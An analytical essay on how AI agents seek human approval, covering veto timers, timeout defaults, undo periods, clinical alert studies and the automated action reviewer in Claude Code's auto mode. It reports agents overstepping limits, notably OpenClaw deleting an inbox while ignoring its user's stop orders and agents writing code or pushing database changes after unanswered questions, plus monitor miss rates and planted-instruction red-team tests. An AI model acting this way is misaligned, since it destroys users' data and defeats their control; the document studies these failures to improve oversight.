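The window must be about 2.3 times the average gap between checks to give the user a 90% chance of reading a notice in time, and 4.6 times for a 99% chance. The user who checks a phone twice between Friday evening and Monday has an average gap of around 30 hours. The earlier example assumed a 2% chance, which corresponds to a window of 36 minutes. A 90% chance would require 69 hours, which is longer than the weekend.

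These figures are upper limits on v, because a complacent reviewer may see a notice and not open it. Judging the action also takes time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 33 seconds per decision with the fullest display, so a 30-second window would have closed before they decided, even if they had been looking at the screen when it opened. With the barest display they took 16 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds to notice the message. Someone who checks every ten minutes has about a 2% chance of checking in that time.

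People don't check at random. Someone who checks exactly every ten minutes will see every notice within ten minutes, while a random checker with the same average will see 63% of them. Sleep matters more than the pattern of checking. If the random checker sleeps eight hours a night and notices arrive at any hour, a 23-minute window gives about a 60% chance of seeing a notice in time, and lengthening it to an hour or two helps only a little. The window has to be longer than the reviewer's sleep, or the countdown has to pause outside the reviewer's working hours.

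The clock could instead start when the reviewer opens the notice. The agent then never acts on an unopened notice, so the rule works as ask-first when the reviewer is absent and as proceed-unless-vetoed when the reviewer is present.

### Timers in coding agents

Devin, Cognition's coding agent, drafts a plan before it writes code. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning* documentation page, Devin then waits thirty seconds for feedback and proceeds. Users can change this in the settings or click "Wait for my approval".

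It is harder to tell whether Devin still works this way. Cognition's *Dec 24 product update* describes an earlier rule, under which Devin waited for approval if the user had turned off a setting called Agency. The release notes in Cognition's *2025* (2025) introduce the thirty-second wait on 25 March 2025 and a different rule on 15 May. Under the May rule, Devin rated its confidence in each plan as green, yellow or red, proceeded automatically on green and otherwise waited for approval. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced this change and said the company would deprecate the setting that controls automatic proceeding. Yet the documentation still offered that setting in July 2026, in nearly the same words as the March 2025 notes. The documentation is probably out of date and the confidence rule still in force, though Cognition could have restored the timer in 2026. A user who needs Devin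 to wait should say so in the request, as Cognition recommended when it announced the confidence rule.

The confidence rule has no veto window, because Devin starts on a green plan immediately and accepts comments as it works. Whether a user can stop a bad plan before work begins therefore depends on the rating. Cognition reports that green sessions are twice as likely as red ones to end in code that the customer merges, so the rating helps predict wasted effort. But it measures whether Devin expects to finish the task, and Devin could be confident about a request it has misread.

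A bad plan for a coding task usually wastes only some time and computing credit, so a thirty-second veto window is reasonable if the developer is watching. A developer who has gone to lunch has almost no chance to stop the plan in that time.

Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away from the page, Jules, Google's coding agent, will eventually approve its own plan, so "there is no need to babysit." The document doesn't give the length of the timer, so a user can't tell from it how long they can be away before Jules approves the plan.

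Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines every plan that doesn't require a person's approval, before Jules runs any code. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failures. If that is a relative reduction and 20 in 100 tasks failed before, about 18 fail now. This is a useful gain for a small delay, and probably more than a timer achieves when nobody is watching. But the figure only covers task failures, so it doesn't show how often the second agent catches a plan that would work but do something the user never wanted.

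### What a timeout means

When a timer runs out, the software has to treat silence as either a yes or a no. This can go wrong even when silence formally means no, as in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Cursor has a planning mode, in which the agent is supposed to work out an approach before it changes any code. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking for this mode in the prompt and then switching to another task. The user missed the agent's request for permission to enter planning mode, and came back to find that the agent believed the user had rejected planning. According to a reply in the thread, these requests expire after 15 seconds, and if one expires while the user is in another program, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected planning mode. Someone who checks every ten minutes has a 2.5% chance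 of answering in time.

Refusing by default is usually cautious, but here the request was for a safeguard, so refusing it let the agent go ahead without a plan. The user had also already answered the question in their prompt, and the approval request only overturned that answer.

The suggested remedies are to select planning mode by hand before submitting the prompt, or to approve all mode changes automatically. Automatic approval would presumably also let the agent switch from planning to writing code without asking. System notifications can alert the user, but they don't extend the 15 seconds.

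Choosing a default for an unanswered question is even harder, because the question may have no answer that means "no". A bug report from February 2026, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, describes an agent that asked questions about a plan, got no answer in time and built the plan while still in planning mode. It also tried to push changes to a database. A reply called this a known issue and said the best workaround was to answer before the timeout.

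Designers could avoid both problems by setting a separate timeout default for each kind of request and choosing the one that does the least. After a timeout, the agent would not carry out a proposed deletion, but it would apply a proposed safeguard, and if it had asked a question it would stop until someone answered. The agent should also learn that the request expired rather than that a person refused it, because a refusal is evidence of what the user wants.

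### The OpenClaw incident

A veto can also fail even when the reviewer notices the problem and objects immediately. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports how this happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

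According to posts Willison reproduces, Yue asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it filled the model's context, the text the model can work with at one time. The software then *compacted* the context by replacing older text with a shorter version, which left out the instruction to wait.

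The agent began deleting. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while a speaker whom Ahmed quotes said it was the entire inbox.

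The story depends on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it was real. But OpenClaw's code from that month would have produced exactly this behaviour.

Two things failed. The first was the instruction to wait, which existed only as text in the model's context. OpenClaw already had an enforced alternative. *Exec approvals*, a January 2026 documentation page from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, describes a gate that holds a command until a person allows it and treats a timeout as a denial. OpenClaw's current documentation of the same name adds that the gate also denies by default if the software has no way to ask. The commands in Yue's screenshot went through OpenClaw's tool for running commands, so this gate could have held them, whatever compaction did to the conversation. But it would have needed careful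 settings. A user who clicked the gate's "always allow" button for a harmless mail search might also have allowed deletion, if the permission covered the whole mail program.

Afterwards the agent said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule is still only an instruction that nothing enforces, though it may survive compaction better than the first one did.

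The second failure was in the stop channel. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software previously ended a run only when it received the command "/stop" or one of six messages: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match, so "STOP" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" and Yue's other messages did not.

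Within days, the developers added more stop phrases, including "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her orders now stop the agent. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists twenty English phrases. Matching is still strict, so "stop deleting my email" doesn't count. By default, the software passes any other message to the model at its next step as guidance, which the model may not follow. Users can instead choose a setting under which any new message aborts the current run. That seems the better default for an agent that can delete things, since a needless pause wastes a minute or so.

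The earlier formula for harmful actions under proceed-unless-vetoed, 1 − vd, assumes that every objection works. If an objection succeeds with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − vdq. Yue saw and understood what was happening, so v and d were both 1, but q was zero until she reached the computer. An enforced gate would have prevented the deletions, while a working stop command would only have limited them, because the agent had already started when she first objected. Users can estimate q in advance by telling the agent to stop during a task that doesn't matter.

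### Undo periods

An undo period comes after the action, as in act-and-notify, but some features called "undo" are really veto windows. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. This short window works because the sender has just pressed the button and is still looking at the screen, so m is close to zero. If an agent sends the email while its user is elsewhere, the same 30 seconds offer very little protection.

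Gmail's trash folder provides a true undo period, normally 30 days. If OpenClaw only moved Yue's email there, as the word "trash" in one of its comments suggests, she had a month to retrieve it. An undo period can be that long because it doesn't delay good actions, whereas a 30-day veto window would make the agent useless. Even someone who checks messages every three days on average is almost certain to check within 30 days. The user can also discover a mistake by looking for an email and finding it gone.

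But a user can easily miss a loss that has no immediate effect. The owner of the two photo-storage accounts might not open the older one for a year, long after its thirty days have expired. An undo period also does nothing about harm that occurs before the reversal, such as a colleague reading a confidential file. And the agent must not be able to end the period itself, as an agent with permission to delete email may be able to do by emptying the trash.

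### The silence procedure

Diplomats use a form of proceed-unless-vetoed called the *silence procedure*. A chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes a decision unless a member objects before then. In March 2020, when the pandemic prevented delegates from meeting, the United Nations General Assembly authorised its president to put draft decisions through a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. In February 2003, Belgium and France broke silence at NATO by objecting to a proposal to begin planning the defence of Turkey before the Iraq war, and the alliance had to take the matter to a committee on which France didn't sit.

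Silence is better evidence of agreement in this setting than it is from someone using a coding agent. Each member has staff whose job includes reading the drafts and who have often negotiated the text beforehand. Three days is usually enough time for them to consult their capital. Under the rules, an objection in any wording stops the decision.

Even so, silence isn't always agreement. A small mission may not have enough staff to study every draft, and a government that dislikes a text may not want to be the only one to object. An employee notified by an agent that the boss installed could feel the same reluctance.

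Few people would accept a three-day delay for each of an agent's actions, but some parts of the procedure don't depend on the length of the delay. An agent can send its notice to a named person who has agreed to read it, and the software can treat any reply other than a clear yes as an objection. A chair can extend the deadline when a delegation needs more time, and a button to extend the deadline on an agent's notice would help a reviewer who has doubts but can't yet justify a veto.

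## What medicine learned from alerts and default orders

Most people who supervise an agent are more like hospital doctors, who answer a computer's questions in between other work, than diplomats, who have staff whose job is to read each draft. Hospitals have used versions of both defaults for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured the results.

Doctors order drugs, tests and consultations through software. Some orders trigger an *alert*, a message that interrupts the doctor about a problem such as a bad drug interaction. As under ask-first, the order doesn't go through until the doctor responds. A *hard stop* is an alert that gives the doctor no option to continue. A *default order* is placed by the software itself and goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it, as under proceed-unless-vetoed.

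Alerts are a loose match because the software checks a doctor's prescription, while with an agent a person checks the software's proposed action. A doctor who *overrides* an alert, by clicking past it, is sticking to a decision, often with knowledge of the patient that the software lacks. A user may have had no opinion about an agent's command until the prompt appeared. Default orders are a closer match, but hospitals mostly use them for care they already want more of, so a doctor's failure to object usually does less harm than a user's could with an agent.

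### Alerts that doctors click past

Clinicians override most warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated the average override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. A review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%.

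Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides afterward. These reviewers considered 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts the range was 0% to 95%, so the share of appropriate overrides depends heavily on the hospital, the alerts and probably the reviewers.

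*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, doctors rightly overrode 41 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode 19. If all the acceptances were also correct, doctors heeded about two thirds of the warnings they should have heeded. This estimate is rough because the sample came only from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts.

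"Alert fatigue" can mean that doctors receive too many messages to pick out the useful ones, or that they stop noticing a message they have seen many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for both in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost none of the drug alerts.

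Clinicians accepted reminders 30% less often for each additional reminder they received per visit. A clinician who averages five reminders a visit would accept them only about a third as often as one who averages two. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

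About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats, and these achieved little. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. When they had accepted the first alert, they still overrode 58% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already dealt with the problem.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians paid less attention to new reminders over time. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of the six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study, and that one was for flu vaccination, which fewer patients need late in the season. But six is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of messages a year may have been paying little attention to new reminders from the start. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about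 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Drug interaction alerts can change what clinicians prescribe, but it isn't clear that they help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies that compared care with and without the alerts, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians prescribed as the software advised. The results were compatible with either a large reduction or a moderate increase in harmful interactions, and death rates didn't clearly differ.

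*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. It reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and most of the studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Its strongest evidence came from a study of dosing alerts for patients with poor kidney function, a fact about the individual patient that the doctor may not have in mind. The two reviews are compatible if such alerts help patients and general warnings about drug pairs mostly don't. But Holbrook and colleagues applied stricter standards to the studies they included, so some of the difference may come from weaker studies in the more favourable review.

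### A hard stop that delayed treatment

In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomized trial of a warning that doctors couldn't simply click past, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding.

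When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one of these drugs for a patient on the other, a window appeared with the message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around this by stating on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

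The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, the hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) under the usual arrangement.

After six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of the four was harmed. Before the trial, the board had worried that the control group's patients would go without a protection that seemed obviously good.

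The measure of success counts every dropped order, whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed it. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the hard stop prevented some 85 additional orders. If all four delays were among those, it delayed one urgent treatment for every 21 additional orders it stopped. That could still be worthwhile if enough of the other orders would have caused bleeding, but the count doesn't show how many would have.

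Clinicians could have got around the block by phoning the pharmacist in all four cases, so having a way around it wasn't enough. At another hospital, described in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist to override an alert, and the pharmacist explained why the drugs were a dangerous pair. They still overrode 65% of the alerts, which is an ordinary rate, but they had heard the reason first, whereas someone who clicks "ignore" may not have read it.

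### Orders that go ahead unless someone objects

#### Prescriptions

Two versions of a prescribing default at the University of Pennsylvania show how much a default's effect depends on its design. In 2012, some of the university's clinics began displaying only generic drugs at first, though doctors could still call up the brand names. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) reports that generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points more in these clinics than in those that kept the old display. In a later version, the software substituted a generic regardless of which drug the doctor chose, unless the doctor ticked a box marked "dispense as written". The share of generics rose from 75% to 98%, according to Penn Medicine.

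Doctors still objected when they had a reason. They ticked the box on about 2% of prescriptions for most drugs, but on 22% for Synthroid, a thyroid medicine whose generic version has different hormone levels. A veto should work this way, and it was easy here because the doctors already knew which drug was the exception. Both studies counted prescriptions, so they can show savings for patients and hospitals but not whether anyone's health improved.

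A default can also reduce differences in treatment between groups of patients. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* describes a health system that made 90 days the default supply for cholesterol-lowering drugs. The share of prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 71% to 92%, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients fell from 20 percentage points to 7. Doctors changed the drug or its strength within 90 days about as often as before, so the longer supply doesn't seem to have committed more patients to the wrong drug or strength.

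However, few doctors check preset values, and the software that reviews their prescriptions sometimes misses the errors too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The ordering system preset the dose of a nasal spray to 2, meaning two sprays in each nostril, which is right for adults. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril. The review software treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, so it did not flag children's prescriptions when doctors left the preset dose in place.

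Before April 2024, the software flagged two to four wrong doses of this spray a month. Then pharmacists noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had apparently been prescribing large numbers of double doses to children without noticing, and the automated check had missed them.

#### A thirty-second veto

The Shanghai hospital also uses a veto window like those in some coding agents. If a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription that the software has questioned, a pharmacist who is online can review it. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription can go ahead.

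In 2024, pharmacists answered 79% of these 1,384 reviews in time and let the other 295 time out. The earlier estimate for someone who checks messages every ten minutes on average was 5%. The pharmacists presumably did better because reviewing prescriptions is their job and they were logged in to do it. They disapproved of 20% of the prescriptions they answered. If they would have disapproved of the same share of the rest, the time limit prevented about 60 objections. Doctors could reject an objection by giving a reason, and did so in 60 of 220 cases.

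#### HIV tests

Between 2011 and 2013, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues randomly varied how staff offered HIV tests in a hospital emergency department. I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED* (2016) reports the results for the 4,800 patients who weren't offered money.

| Offer | Wording | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Patients could let staff know if they wanted a test | 38.0% |
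| Active choice | "Would you like a test today?" | 51.3% |
| Opt-out | "You will be tested unless you decline" | 65.9% |

An editorial published with the trial called the opt-in offer unrealistic because a clinician who mentions a test would normally ask whether the patient wants it. An agent under an ask-first rule also asks, so the fairer comparison is with active choice, where patients were asked directly. Opt-out beat active choice by about 15 percentage points, roughly half its lead over opt-in. The rest of that lead came from asking patients directly instead of leaving them to request the test.

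*Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports that, across the whole trial, opt-out raised test acceptance by 24 percentage points over opt-in, while a $10 payment raised it by 15. The difference between opt-in and opt-out was about 15 points smaller for patients at high risk of infection, who accepted more tests in general, so the default had the most influence on people with less reason to be tested.

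The main outcome was whether patients agreed to a test, which doesn't show whether they were diagnosed earlier or became healthier. Patients don't seem to resent the opt-out approach. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction with Emergency Department Opt-In and Opt-Out* (White, Scribner and colleagues, 2012) found that 95% were satisfied with opt-in testing and 94% with opt-out. But the survey included only patients who had been tested, so it would have missed complaints from those who declined.

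#### Palliative care

The largest of these trials did follow patients. Katherine Courtright and colleagues worked with 11 American hospitals to order a palliative care consultation by default for seriously ill patients aged 65 or over. Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and help patients decide what treatment they want. The hospitals switched to the default at different times, and doctors could cancel any order. The main analysis, published in 2024, covered 24,065 patients who stayed in hospital at least three days.

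The share of patients who received a consultation rose from 17% to 44%, and consultations came about a day earlier. More patients left with a do-not-resuscitate order or went on to hospice care. But the median length of stay, the trial's main outcome, hardly changed, and about as many patients died in hospital as before.

A default order can remove the need for a decision, but someone still has to carry it out. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to the National Institute on Aging, yet only 44% of the patients had a consultation. Roughly half of the orders must therefore have been neither cancelled nor carried out. The hospitals had not been asked to hire more palliative care staff, which Penn Medicine suggests may have been the reason.

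Penn Medicine also reports a secondary analysis in which consultation shortened the median stay by an estimated 9.6% among patients who had one only because of the default. This is consistent with the main result, because the default brought consultations to an extra 27% of patients. A reduction of that size among them would shorten stays overall by less than 3%, too little for the trial to detect reliably. A shorter stay also isn't always better for the patient.

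The trial in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an agent does, because an algorithm picked out its 562 patients with advanced cancer from their records. A palliative care order then went ahead by default, and a doctor who opted out had to give a reason. Consultations rose from 8% to 44%. Near the end of life, 6% of patients received cancer drugs, compared with 16% under usual care, so the default apparently changed treatment as well as referrals. The trial can't show how much the default and the required reason each contributed, because it tested them together. Having to justify a veto presumably discourages some good objections as well as careless ones.

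### Fewer and better alerts

The obvious way to reduce alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the redesign kept every clinically significant alert, the proportion of alerts that were significant rose from about one in twelve to about one in three.

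Override rates stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced their alerts, according to the 2024 review that found a 90% override rate. Fewer alerts still save time, but doctors have little reason to pay more attention to the remaining ones unless a larger share of them is useful.

Hospitals can also match the strength of an alert to the danger. The Shanghai hospital has three alert levels, and Tang and colleagues counted how many flagged prescriptions each level stopped in 2024.

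| Level | What the doctor has to do | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The top figure is expected, since the software wouldn't issue those prescriptions without a change. The middle one is more interesting, because doctors could override a warning by typing a reason, and more than half of the time they didn't. But the hospital assigned levels by type of problem, so the warnings may also have been more convincing than the reminders. Tang and colleagues did not independently check whether the flagged prescriptions were wrong or measure what happened to patients.

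Doctors can keep paying attention to narrow alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appeared only when a genetic test showed that a patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had never taken such a painkiller, but only 40% for patients who had. Doctors evidently gave more weight to a patient's past experience with the drug than to the genetic result, and "patient tolerated this before" is also among the most common reasons for overrides in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

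Some recent systems use that kind of information to remove alerts automatically. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes searching a patient's records for evidence that they have already tolerated a drug. Other systems use machine learning to predict which alerts a particular doctor will override, and suppress them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes this as feasible, based on single-site studies.

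Hiding warnings based on the patient's history seems safer than hiding them based on the doctor's past responses. If a patient took penicillin last year without trouble, that is a reason to think the allergy warning is wrong. If a doctor always ignores such warnings, either the warnings or the doctor may be wrong, and software trained on the doctor's responses would hide correct warnings along with incorrect ones. An agent that learns from its user's approvals when to stop asking permission would have the same problem.

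### Lessons for agents

The evidence on repeated alerts applies almost directly to agents. If a user has refused to let an agent delete a folder, asking again an hour later will probably get the same answer and make the user less receptive to the next request. The agent should remember the answer and ask again only when something relevant has changed, and it should begin the new request by saying what changed.

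Anyone who puts a hard stop on a class of actions should first check whether any of them could be urgently needed. A company might reasonably block an agent from restarting its main server without approval, but if the server hangs at night, it needs restarting immediately. The Philadelphia trial suggests that an emergency phone number isn't enough. Somebody should be responsible for answering blocked requests within a set time, and the agent should keep trying to reach that person.

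In medicine, defaults have worked best when the action was routine and the person with the veto could recognise an exception at once, as doctors could with Synthroid. Users who know their own calendar can do the same when an agent proposes to move a meeting. They usually can't when it proposes to change a database setting, so a low rate of objections there would be weak evidence that the changes were good.

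The nasal spray case suggests a risk in how agents describe their actions. Doctors saw the same number, 2, that the checking software received, but it meant different things in the two systems. A user could similarly misread a notice that an agent will "apply the standard 30-day clean-up". The user can judge the action better if the agent works out the result and reports that it will delete 212 files, the oldest from 2016.

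## How current agents divide actions between rules, models and people

Hospital software lets most orders through, attaches a warning to some and blocks a few. Coding agents now sort their actions in a similar way, except that a second model does much of the checking. Most actions run without notifying anyone. The second model can block the riskier ones, and a person has to decide only on those that remain unresolved.

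This arrangement spread quickly. Wang and colleagues found no product in April 2026 that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This is still true of the main coding agents in that each returns to a person in some circumstances, but many sessions never reach that point. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automated reviewer refused at least one action in only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto.

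### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's version is called *auto mode*. Anthropic says some actions, such as reading a file or searching for a phrase, run immediately because they can't change anything. Actions that match a narrow standing rule, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, also run immediately.

Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Developers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect the edits later and reverse them. This is close to act-and-notify, because the record of changes serves as the notice.

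Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to the automated reviewer. The reviewer is a model that first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it approves the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reasons about the action before answering again, and the second answer determines whether the action runs.

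The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It withholds the results because attackers plant instructions in web pages and files. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

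More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logging or sending internal data to outsiders. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the specific action, not just something related to it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The reviewer should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

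After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it continues the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person first and does not proceed without approval. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026.

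| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more overreach through. If 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful, adding the reasoning avoids blocking about 80 good actions and misses one more harmful action. Anthropic's choice is therefore sensible if one missed harmful action does less harm than about 80 needless blocks. A needless block usually means a single retry, so the choice looks right for routine coding and doubtful for anything that touches a live database.

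With both checks, about 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions would run, and the automated reviewer would block 4 of the 990 good ones. On these figures, it does better in both respects than the human reviewer in the earlier example, who answered every request but let 8.6 harmful actions run and held up about 30 good ones.

The 17% figure is uncertain, however, because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

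In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval request, though its study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people do.

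The limits of three consecutive blocks and twenty total blocks probably catch different situations. If false alarms came at random at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, so a run of three nearly always reflects something about the task. Twenty blocks would accumulate after about 5,000 harmless actions, so that limit mostly has a person check very long sessions. Real false alarms cluster, which makes runs of three more common than this estimate, but the two limits should still catch different situations.

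Anthropic has hired outsiders to test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

The second test is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even without one. Most of the protection evidently came from the agent itself. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

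### From preview to default

Auto mode began as an option. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* describes the March 2026 release as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps.

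According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions started by a script and sessions in a configuration for American health data still begin in manual mode.

Most users will probably keep the setting these changes gave them, since people rarely revisit such settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who never chose auto mode may not know about this advice, and to follow it they will have to change the setting or write an ask rule.

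### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from ordinary use is its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm was more common in those with manual approval (6.3%) than in those with auto mode (2.4%). The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

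The two percentages count harm of 7 or more, but the gap persisted at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those with riskier work may have kept manual approval, which would make auto mode look safer by comparison. The bias could also go the other way, because auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, giving it more chances to do harm in each session.

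Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so auto mode could still have a higher overall rate of harmful sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be harmful, making auto mode slightly worse. For auto mode to be worse, its sessions would have to be flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That may be unlikely, but Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule it out.

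"Manual approval" is also a loose label, because many users in that mode had told Claude Code to stop asking about some commands, so a person may never have seen a request for the harmful action. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people really use it, but much weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with a reviewer who reads every request.

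### How standing rules widen

An approval prompt can let the user set a standing rule for future actions as well as decide on the current one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the answers a user can give before ChatGPT acts in a connected app. The user can refuse, allow the action once, allow this action and future low-risk ones in the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. With either of the last two answers, ChatGPT can take later actions that the rule covers without another prompt.

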